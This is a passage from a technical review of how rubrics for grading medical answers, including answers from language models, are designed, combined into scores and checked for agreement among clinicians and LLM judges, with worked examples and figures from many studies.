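Even so, the two formats often rank students similarly. Mahmoud found a correlation of 0.86 between them for 71 students. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) reports that the two scores shared between 35% and 87% of their variation at each of 20 stations. The figure was lowest at a station where the average mark was 98%, which left little variation to share. In both studies a single examiner usually filled in both forms, so the results show how far the formats overlap but not whether two examiners would agree.

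### Evidence from answers to patients

Bologna and colleagues ran a similar comparison on medical answers. They collected three answers to each of 100 questions from real patients, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1, making 300 question-answer pairs. Six physicians rated correctness, relevance and communication of risks, with three rating each pair. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer.

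| Quality | Kappa, sentence by sentence | Kappa, whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.90 and 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Relevance | 0.32 and 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Communication of risks | 0.43 and 0.27 | 0.24 |

The sentence column has two figures because Bologna and colleagues scored the sentences in two ways. The first method kept three levels for each sentence. The second combined the sentence ratings into a single verdict on the whole answer, so that one incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect and one relevant sentence made it relevant.

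A physician can often check whether a sentence is correct without the rest of the answer, but relevance depends on how the sentences work together. Risks are harder to judge because the rater has to notice what is missing. Breaking the answer up did not reliably help raters do this, but Bologna and colleagues suggest that a checklist of risks might.

The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks. The table gives Randolph's kappa, which, like PABAK, can be high when nearly everything gets the same label. Average correctness in the sentence ratings ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, so the physicians had few errors to disagree about.

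Sentence ratings also changed the comparison between physicians and models. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated as a whole but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. They were shorter than the models' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. The overall ratings probably rewarded thoroughness here, although critics of exam checklists worry that lists do this. Rating sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer, but rating only three sentences gave similar results for about half the effort.

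This experiment changed the unit that physicians judged but used the same five-point scale, from "disagree" to "agree", in both designs. A rubric can vary the unit and the number of levels separately. For example, it could ask a yes-or-no question about a whole answer or grade every sentence from 1 to 5. Before calculating agreement, Bologna and colleagues merged the five levels into three, because distinctions such as "agree" versus "partially agree" added variation but no useful information. That is an argument for fewer levels, though they did not set out to test it.

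In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026), two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini, compared 1,500 answers about eye cases with expert-written reference answers. Kappa between the judges was 0.599 for the yes-or-no question of whether an answer could cause harm and 0.369 for whether that harm was mild, moderate or severe.

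Misaghi and colleagues say that yes-or-no judgements produced more agreement, as expected. But agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.823, on where the correct diagnosis appeared in a model's list, a question with more than two possible answers. That position is easy to check against a reference, whereas rating severity requires predicting what would happen to the patient. The judges also agreed poorly on whether a treatment plan was complete, partial or incomplete, with a kappa of 0.351. How much interpretation a question requires may therefore matter at least as much as the number of possible answers.

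The yes-or-no question did not give the judges a common standard either. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 22.5% of the answers from the strongest group of commercial models as potentially harmful, while o4-mini marked 33.2%. Both had the same instructions but apparently applied different thresholds for harm. Both judges are language models, so these figures do not measure agreement between clinicians.

### Scores that separate omissions from errors

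Extra levels can record what kind of failure occurred as well as how bad it was. In the cancer-care rubric, criteria about decisions, use of evidence and the patient's current status have four possible outcomes. These include half credit for partly meeting a criterion and a half-point deduction for an error. Graders can give partial credit only when a criterion explicitly allows it, and scores run from 0 to 100.

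Suppose that three responses each meet three out of five such criteria and differ on the other two:

| The other two criteria | Score with four outcomes | Score with yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Both partly met | 80 | 60 |
| Both omitted | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 60 |

When 30 models had to determine the stage of a patient's cancer, they made errors on 48.2% of the decision criteria and omissions on 3.1%. When they had to plan follow-up after treatment, they made errors on 1.0% and omissions on 30.4%. A yes-or-no rubric would have recorded all of these as "not met", even though a model that misapplies staging rules needs a different remedy from one that fails to recommend a scan.

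*Bronchiolitis Simulation Module in the Pediatric Preclerkship Educational Exercises (PRECEDE) Curriculum* describes a 19-item checklist for medical students that also has a middle level, for steps done "partially or incorrectly", so an incomplete step can get the same score as a wrong one. In advice to a patient, leaving out how often to take a drug would score the same as giving ten times the right dose.

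The rubric for cancer care uses yes-or-no criteria for two other qualities, faithfulness to the patient's record and adherence to safety rules. Clinicians and the LLM judge gave the same label to 85% and 91% of these criteria, compared with 69% to 78% of the criteria with four outcomes. The gap is not strong evidence that two levels are better, because percent agreement tends to be higher when there are fewer labels and when one label is much more common, and models met most of the yes-or-no criteria.

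The clinicians agreed with one another on 69% to 78% of the criteria with four outcomes, about as often as they agreed with the judge. They agreed least on the patient's current status, which required them to decide whether there was enough evidence. Splitting a criterion that bundles several requirements into separate yes-or-no criteria may avoid some uses of "partly met".

### When each format is more reliable

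The task often affects agreement more than the format does. *Ready to run the wards?* reports correlations between raters who used both formats to assess 24 medical students.

| Task | Checklist | Graded scale |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Physical examination | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Presenting a case | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Inserting a cannula into a vein | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The formats never differ by more than 0.13, which means little with 24 students, while the tasks differ by more than 0.4.

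Yes-or-no criteria are most reliable when a rater can see the answer directly. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports an ICC of 0.99 for 22 steps of washing and putting on a gown and gloves. The closest equivalent in a written reply is a criterion that raters can check by looking for particular words, such as whether the reply names a drug interaction. A yes-or-no format helps much less when the question still requires clinical judgement, as the disagreements among HealthBench's physicians show.

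Graded judgements of the whole reply work better when the quality being scored depends on how the reply's parts fit together, as relevance did in Bologna and colleagues' experiment. They also help with borderline cases, where a forced yes or no produces the most disagreement. When the two formats diverge, Khan and Khan recommend using the checklist to decide who passes and the global rating to help with borderline students. Their correlations can't show that this would make decisions more reliable, but the division suits the chest-pain reply. A yes-or-no item can check whether its first two sentences tell the man to call emergency services, and a clinician can grade how likely he is to understand that he must not wait.

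## How separate criteria are combined into one score

A reply can receive both a yes-or-no result for the ambulance advice and a clinician's grade for clarity. A developer who wants a single score needs a rule for combining them, and different rules can rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

Decision theorists call a rule compensatory if strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. Under a non-compensatory rule, a bad result on one critical criterion limits the total regardless of the other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this distinction to tests of general ability in machines, and it applies equally well to rubrics.

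### Averages and weighted sums

The simplest compensatory rule is the unweighted average:

score = criteria met / number of criteria

In the chest-pain example, the long reply meets four of the six positive criteria and the short reply meets three, so they score 67% and 50% when all criteria count equally. This ranks the wrong reply first because telling a man to call an ambulance counts the same as using plain language. Giving the criteria different points corrects the order, with the long reply scoring 53% and the short reply 63%.

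HealthBench's weighted sum also has penalties:

score = (positive points earned − penalty points triggered) / total positive points

In HealthBench, a single response can score below zero because the floor of zero applies only to a model's average over all conversations. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for test cases drawn from online medical forums but raises every negative case score to zero.

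There is another way to count penalties. Suppose that a rubric has criteria worth +10, +5, +5 and −8, and that a response earns 15 points but triggers the penalty. HealthBench's rule gives it (15 − 8) / 20, or 35%. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat an avoided penalty as credit:

score = (positive points earned + penalty points avoided) / (total positive points + total penalty points)

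This response avoids no penalties, so it scores 15 / 28, or 54%.

| Response | Dividing by positive points only | Crediting avoided penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 15 points, avoids the penalty | 75% | 82% |
| Earns 15 points, triggers the penalty | 35% | 54% |
| Earns 5 points, triggers the penalty | −15% | 18% |
| Says nothing | 0% | 29% |

The penalty lowers the score by 40 percentage points under HealthBench's rule and by 29 under the rule that credits avoided penalties. The second rule also gives 29% to an empty response, so it would reward the hypothetical adviser in Wu and colleagues' study who never recommends anything. Setting a minimum score of zero for each response, as Yan and colleagues do, would raise the −15% in the table to 0%, giving a dangerous response the same score as a useless one.

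Without such a floor, the two rules always rank responses to the same question in the same order. In this example, the second rule adds 8 to the net points and divides by 28 instead of 20. The choice matters more when a developer averages scores over many questions, because crediting avoided penalties raises the scores and narrows their range on questions with heavy penalties.

A rubric writer can make the same choice through wording alone. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) words its pitfall criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns points for avoiding the pitfall. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every weight was positive, so their formula reduced to an ordinary weighted average.

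### ClinConsensus and its threshold of ten

Zheng and colleagues chose a threshold rule for ClinConsensus because an average can reward a few scattered correct points in a response that leaves out safety checks and follow-up.

Its 2,500 cases come from 36 specialties, and physicians wrote them or adapted them from real cases. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria. Most cases in a pilot needed between 28 and 32, and a fixed number allows the same threshold for every case. Some criteria, such as showing respect for the user, recur across many cases, while others concern a particular drug, dose or test result.

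With N criteria and a threshold of k, a response that meets s criteria scores

score = max(0, s − k + 1) / (N − k + 1)

In ClinConsensus N is 30 and k is 10, so the score is max(0, s − 9) / 21.

| Criteria met | Share of criteria | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The tenth criterion and every later one each add 4.8 percentage points. A plain pass rate would instead jump from 0% to 100% at the tenth criterion and stay the same at all the others.

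To set the threshold, Zheng and colleagues had hospital physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians score the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. This probably reflects how briefly physicians write more than how well they practise. Zheng and colleagues describe the threshold as a reference point for how much physicians state explicitly and caution that it is not a pass mark for clinical use.

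Across eleven models, average accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 52.1% and the threshold score from 17.8% to 32.9%. The threshold score was 19 to 22 points lower for every model, mostly because the formula subtracts nine criteria from every response that clears the threshold. GPT-5.2 met an average of 15.6 criteria, so even if all its responses had cleared the threshold, it would have scored about 32%, close to the 32.9% it got. Zheng and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that many responses earn isolated points without reaching the threshold. Both measures ranked the models in the same order, and moving the threshold anywhere between 6 and 16 barely changed that order.

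Counts of individual responses are better evidence that the threshold catches real omissions. Of the 27,500 responses, 2,608 met eight or nine criteria and so scored zero, and four-fifths of what they missed was clinical content specific to the case. In 160 cases, no model met ten criteria. In one, about a cancer patient with possible lung inflammation from immunotherapy, every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps. The benchmark is hard partly by design, though, because Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which three screening models scored above 50%.

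Any ten criteria satisfy the threshold, so a response can reach it without meeting the critical ones. One case concerns a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure who had chest pain and sweating at night. Its criteria include treating the situation as an emergency and giving follow-up advice. A response that meets 20 criteria scores 52.4% whether it fails to treat the situation as an emergency or leaves out the follow-up advice.

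Zheng and colleagues show that models rarely reach the threshold of ten through general criteria alone. This was possible in about half of the cases, but only about 1% of the responses that cleared the threshold in those cases had no case-specific content. A response with case-specific content can still omit the most important decision, for example by naming the right blood test without mentioning an ambulance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect the severity of errors, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

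### Conjunctive groups

A conjunctive rule can protect a critical criterion because the other criteria in its group earn nothing without it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups. For triage, these cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The score is

score = weight of the groups fully satisfied / weight of all groups

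A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. A triggered penalty fails the whole group. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence describing something, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the response contains.

Awarding a group's points only when all its criteria are met changes how much each criterion affects the score. Suppose four criteria carry 5 points each and a model meets each one independently with probability p. Under a weighted sum, raising its chance of meeting one criterion by ten percentage points adds 0.5 points on average. If the four criteria form an all-or-nothing group, the same improvement adds an average of 0.1 × 20 × p³ points, which is about 1.5 when p is 0.9 but only 0.05 when p is 0.3. Improvement on one criterion therefore raises the score much more when the model already usually meets the others.

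The result depends heavily on the grouping. In the chest-pain checklist, one could group the criteria by subject:

- calling an ambulance, not driving and avoiding harm (24 points)
- naming a heart attack and other causes (10 points)
- explaining habits and using plain language (6 points)

The short reply misses at least one criterion in every group and scores zero, while the long reply scores 40%. If the ambulance advice is instead grouped with naming a heart attack and avoiding harm, and the advice not to drive is grouped with other causes, the short reply scores 65% and the long reply scores 15%.

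### Vetoes and overall ratings

A veto multiplies the score by zero if the response fails a critical criterion:

score = gate × weighted sum, where the gate is 0 after a critical failure and 1 otherwise

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a task in which the agent programs a cutting machine. The agent scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however closely the simulated part matches the design. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests agents on long professional projects, gives its "fatal-gate" criteria a weight of zero and checks them separately, so passing one earns no points.

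A veto can also use graded judgements. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to zero if any essential criterion gets less than half marks, or if two or more get at least half but not full marks. One essential criterion can therefore fall short of full marks without triggering the veto, as long as it gets at least half.

*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, has a softer version:

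score = max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average))

Non-critical criteria can only lower this score, by at most 0.3, so they can never make up for a critical failure. But a response that meets one of two critical criteria can still get 50%. That may be reasonable for a slide deck, but not for a reply that recognises an overdose and doesn't tell the user to get help.

The next table applies these rules to the two chest-pain replies, using the same judgements throughout.

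| Rule | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 67% | 50% |
| Weighted sum, dividing by positive points | 53% | 63% |
| Weighted sum, crediting avoided penalties | 65% | 73% |
| Threshold of four criteria out of six | 33% | 0% |
| Conjunctive groups, by subject | 40% | 0% |
| Conjunctive groups, ambulance with heart attack | 15% | 65% |
| Veto on the ambulance criterion | 0% | 63% |
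| Softer veto from *PPT-Eval* | 0% | 82% |

Three of the eight rules prefer the reply that buries the ambulance in its last sentence.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having an LLM judge combine the criteria. The judge reads the question, the response and the whole checklist, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights and lets the judge treat a fatal omission as decisive. Gunjal and colleagues got their best training results this way, and they say fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". However, nobody can recompute the rating from separate judgements, so a developer cannot tell whether a response got a 6 because it failed to advise calling an ambulance or because its prose was clumsy.

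### Where the weights come from

Physicians set the points in HealthBench one criterion at a time. Other rubric writers first sort criteria into tiers and then give each tier a number. Gunjal and colleagues use 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which scores financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, deliberately spaces its tiers unevenly, so that within a category one "ultra important" error outweighs up to five important ones. Its weights come from a fixed formula whose constants the designers set by judgement. Wu and colleagues instead weight errors by the severity of the harm.

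Language models increasingly assign the weights too. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) instruct a model to assign 8 to 10 points for safety or critical accuracy, 4 to 7 for completeness, and 1 to 3 for minor details and style. The same bands apply to penalties.

The published example shows that the model doesn't always follow these instructions. A 74-year-old with mild heart trouble asks how many more years they can expect to live. The rubric has 69 positive points, including 8 for asking about lifestyle and 6 for an empathetic tone. A dismissive reply would miss the 6 points for empathy and another 5 for a neutral tone, and it would trigger a 4-point penalty. This 15-point loss for tone is three times the 5-point penalty for inaccurate or misleading information.

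Yan and colleagues also have a small language model set weights from −10 to +10, with the extremes for life-critical details. They asked two physicians to check whether the criteria in 50 cases were accurate and relevant, but a relevant criterion can still have the wrong weight. LiveMedBench has only about six criteria per case, so one wrong weight can change a score substantially.

The exact weights may matter little for everyday comparisons. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used items from HealthBench and another benchmark, keeping the criteria and judgements fixed and varying only the method of combining them. The share of response pairs that the rubric ranked correctly stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% across four schemes and two judges. However, all four schemes were compensatory, meaning that strength on some criteria could offset failure on others, and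 even the simplest used importance scores from 1 to 5. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a rubric needs a veto, or about responses that are good except for one dangerous sentence.

### How exams set a pass mark

Medical schools have used the Angoff method to set pass marks. Judges estimate the chance that a borderline student would perform each checklist item, and the pass mark is the sum of those estimates. If they estimate 90%, 60% and 30% for three items, the pass mark is 1.8 out of 3.

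That method is based on what a borderline student would do, which may not be enough to keep a patient safe. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* therefore also tests a "Patient Safety" method on an exam in helping patients move in bed. An item counts as essential only if every judge agrees that leaving it out, or doing it badly or inconsistently, would put the patient at risk. A rubric writer could choose critical criteria the same way. The list might be long, since experts in *Consensus-Based Expert Development of Critical Items for Direct Observation* considered 16 of the 31 items on an ultrasound checklist critical.

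Borderline regression uses a graded scale to set the pass mark for a checklist. In *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*, examiners gave each student a checklist score and a global rating. The researchers fitted a line to these pairs and used it to find the checklist score that matched a "borderline" rating, which was 72 at one station. A developer could do the same with clinicians' grades for a sample of replies. Zheng and colleagues cite related methods as precedents for their threshold, but they averaged all the physicians' answers without identifying the borderline ones.

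Many clinical exams add a conjunctive requirement, a minimum number of stations that a candidate must pass. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, object to fixing this number in advance, because some exams have harder stations than others. They propose fitting a line that relates candidates' total scores to the number of stations they passed. The minimum is the number of stations on that line at the overall pass mark.

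The clinical exam for doctors who qualified abroad and want to practise in the UK adopted this method in 2024. Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, analysed 32,234 attempts. The minimum was nearly always 9 or 10 stations out of 16, and 5.9% of attempts failed on this requirement alone. Under the old fixed minimum of 10, that figure would have been 10.6%. ClinConsensus also has a fixed minimum, a threshold of ten for both easy and hard cases, which keeps scores comparable but is harder to reach in hard cases.

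### Whether strengths should make up for failures

The main argument for compensatory scoring is that it is more reliable. A total uses all the judgements, so errors in different directions partly cancel out. Homer and Russell note that a count of stations passed is less reliable than a total score because it discards how well or badly a candidate did at each station. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* also describes compensatory scoring as generally more reliable. A "killer station", which a candidate must pass whatever their total, is especially hard to defend because one station is too little evidence to fail someone on.

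When failing one critical criterion vetoes a response, a single judging error can reject a flawless one. If a judge wrongly fails each critical criterion 5% of the time, a rubric with four such criteria will veto 19% of flawless responses, assuming independent errors. Taking the majority vote of three independent judges would reduce that to about 3%, but LLM judges often make the same mistakes.

Compensation may also do little harm when the criteria measure related skills, since a candidate who is good at one tends to be good at the others. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 9 of 13 surgical trainees passed whether or not the rules required them to pass at least half of the stations. A sample of 13 would probably be too small to show a difference that affects one candidate in twenty. In Homer's much larger sample, about one in twelve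 attempts that reached the overall pass mark failed because of the station requirement.

The argument against letting met criteria offset failed ones is that some failures cannot be made up for elsewhere in the response. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* states, "Clinical standards are protocols, not tallies." A weighted sum awards a fixed number of points for each criterion however hard it is to meet, and a reminder to drink water is much easier to produce than a correct triage decision. To measure the effect, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed.

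| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Adds a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drops the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each score by about one point. By that standard, the weighted sum barely fell when the key advice was removed, but it rose substantially when name-dropping was added. Grouping the criteria eliminated the gain from name-dropping but didn't increase the penalty for missing advice, probably because removing the advice can't further lower the score of a group that has already failed. Even with failure clauses, removing the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

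A veto on the key advice would penalise a response that omits it far more than a weighted sum would, provided that the judge can apply the veto reliably. Vetoes therefore suit a few criteria that experts all consider essential and that a judge can check directly in the text, such as whether the first two sentences tell the user to call an ambulance. A weighted sum can score everything else. A developer should also report how often the veto applies, because a model that goes from ignoring emergencies to mentioning them too late would otherwise still score zero.

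## How far clinicians agree when they rate model responses

Every rule for combining criteria depends on the judgements that go into it, and in health care these usually come from a small panel. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers. The panel had five or fewer members in 47 studies, and only one or two in 22. Fourteen studies combined several rating methods. Of the rest, 24 used a five-point scale and 23 used a rubric that the researchers had devised. Only 12 of the 71 studies defined a criterion for whether an answer could cause harm.

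Subjectivity was the limitation the studies reported most often. Some raters interpreted the same criterion differently or found it hard to tell neighbouring grades apart. Studies also used the same word with different meanings, so Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study.

Reliability figures from such panels need care, because an ICC can describe either one rater or the average of the whole panel. If one rater's ICC is r, the ICC for the average of k raters is

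k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored diagnoses and prescriptions from models and doctors. The ICCs for the average of all five experts' scores ranged from 0.75, for instructions on taking the medicine, to 0.94, for the Western diagnosis. Working backwards gives an ICC of only about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert's scores.

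### Yes-or-no judgements in HealthBench

The physicians' labels in HealthBench allow a much larger test of yes-or-no criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 labels from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, these disagreements were usually one "met" against one "not met", with no majority.

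The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two people assigning labels at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians' kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.38.

To find where the variation in labels came from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model with terms for the physician and the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation and the criterion for 15.8%. They describe the remaining 81.8% as case-specific and interpret it as inconsistency in physicians' judgements.

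That interpretation overstates the disagreement, because the statistical model has no term for the case. Even when two physicians agree that one reply tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, the difference between the two replies ends up in the remainder.

We can separate the two using the published disagreement rate. For yes-or-no labels, the variance between raters of the same case is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree. That rate is 22%, so the variance between raters is 0.110 out of a total of 0.181.

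| Source of variation in the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are more lenient than others | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Some responses are better, and physicians agree that they are | about 23% |
| Physicians disagree about the particular case | about 58% |

Disagreement about particular cases is still the largest part, but it is closer to three-fifths of the variation than to four-fifths.

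Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest that the yes-or-no format may hide variation, because clinicians in another study reached an ICC of 0.43 on Likert scales, far above their own 2.4%. These two figures aren't comparable, since the 2.4% measures how much raters differ in leniency, and a low value is good. The 0.43 should instead be compared with the kappa of about 0.38. That difference is small and comes from different raters doing different tasks, so it isn't evidence for either format.

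Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The rate did not differ reliably between any two medical specialties. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals, 19.2% for criteria about hedging, and 30.0% for criteria about asking the user for context.

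Differences between criteria explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. But the data cover just 34 criteria, most of which call for a value judgement, so they can't show how well physicians would agree on a criterion as specific as "Tells the user in the first two sentences to call emergency services now."

Disagreement depended more on response quality, which Borgohain and Mariathas measured by the share of labels that were "met". Physicians split on 38.5% of cases in the lowest group, where fewer than half of the labels were "met", and on 1.9% where more than 94% were. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since with two graders per case, responses with 94% of labels "met" can have splits on at most 12% of cases. When Borgohain and Mariathas left the case being rated out of the quality measure, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement, down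 from about 8%. The lowest group also mixes plainly bad responses with borderline ones, so the 38.5% doesn't show that physicians disagree about bad responses.

A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, and the most useful finding concerns missing information.

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
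| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians may agree that a reply should admit that the evidence is unsettled. But when a conversation leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician has to assume the missing details, and their assumptions may differ.

An evaluator could reduce this disagreement by adding the missing details to the test conversation. That would probably help only a little, because the kind of uncertainty explained 3.4% of the variation. It would also make the test less realistic, because real patients leave things out and a good reply may need to ask about them.

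### Three psychiatrists with a five-point rubric

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement on a graded rubric. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After a 90-minute calibration session, they graded eight qualities from 1 to 5, using a written description of each grade. The table shows the ICC for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average grade.

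| Quality | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
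| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even the average of all three psychiatrists had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56.

Despite these low figures, the psychiatrists' grades were usually not far apart. Jafari and colleagues also report that grades differed from the panel's mean by about half a point on average. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 5, that average is 0.44. The ICC is low partly because most grades were high, so the replies differed little from one another.

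Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest. The distance was 0.598 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for replies about ADHD. This difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about a seventh of a grade, and the distance was slightly larger for replies about hallucinations, at 0.602. Better evidence comes from the ten replies the psychiatrists disagreed on most. Seven of them concerned suicide or self-harm, although those two topics made up only a fifth of the set.

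The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries really did differ widely. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 96% of the replies that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews, C reported giving a high grade only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

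Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists have incompatible clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't reconcile. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C emphasised cultural context and the chatbot's lack of information about the user's life. All three also pointed to problems with rating a single reply, such as not knowing who would read it or what would happen months later, and B noted that there is no objective test for a good response.

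The rubric's wording probably contributed too. It defines a 2 on boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires the reply to state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care where needed. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a therapist fits neither description. C could defend a 2 because the disclaimer was missing, while A could defend a 4 because the reply included a referral. With separate yes-or-no criteria for the disclaimer and the referral, they might have agreed on both facts and disagreed only about how much each should count.

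In the rubric printed by Jafari and colleagues, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm". If the psychiatrists followed it, C's high grades for harm mean that C saw the least harm of the three. In describing C's philosophy, Jafari and colleagues take these grades to mean that C saw the most harm, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But if higher grades meant more harm, all three psychiatrists would have considered most of the replies very dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with their high grades for correctness.

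The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show whether A, B and C represent schools of thought or only their own views. It does show that a calibration session and written grades don't guarantee agreement.

### The VERA-MH suicide-risk rubric

Clinicians agreed far more closely in a test of VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), language models played ten users in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six psychologists and counsellors rated each conversation.

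The clinicians rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour: whether it detected a possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each aspect "Best Practice", "Suboptimal" (for flaws unlikely to hurt anyone directly), or "High Potential for Harm", and could choose "Not Relevant" if the user showed no sign of risk. To reach a rating, they worked through a form with 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had given crisis resources, and the most serious problem they found determined the rating.

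Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.82. All three clinicians gave the same rating 75% of the time, and any two of them agreed 83% of the time.

When the clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the rubric's top and bottom categories, "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", which accounted for 27.5% of disagreements. On an ordinary graded scale, most disagreements are between neighbouring categories. On this rubric, one clinician who spots a single serious failing can move a rating from the top category to the bottom, as Bentley and colleagues acknowledge.

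Bentley and colleagues also gave the form to an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority ratings. Three other judges reached 0.77 to 0.82. This doesn't show that the judges are better than a clinician, because a majority rating is less erratic than an individual one. When they treated GPT-4o as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

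For safety, it matters more how often the judges caught serious failures. When a majority of clinicians rated a case "High Potential for Harm", the judges did the same 77 to 85% of the time, so they missed 15 to 23% of these cases. Each judge was very consistent from run to run, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98, so rerunning the same judge would catch few of the failures it missed.

Clinicians agreed much less when they used an early version of VERA-MH. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations with less training and less clearly defined options. Two clinicians gave the same rating in 43% of comparisons overall, and in 36 to 48% depending on the aspect they were rating. Random ratings that used each option as often as the clinicians did would have matched somewhere between 33% and 44% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was at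 most slightly better than chance.

The early judge was also far too lenient. It chose "best practice" in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% of the clinicians' ratings. It never chose "actively damaging", which the clinicians used 7% of the time.

### Why the mental-health results differ

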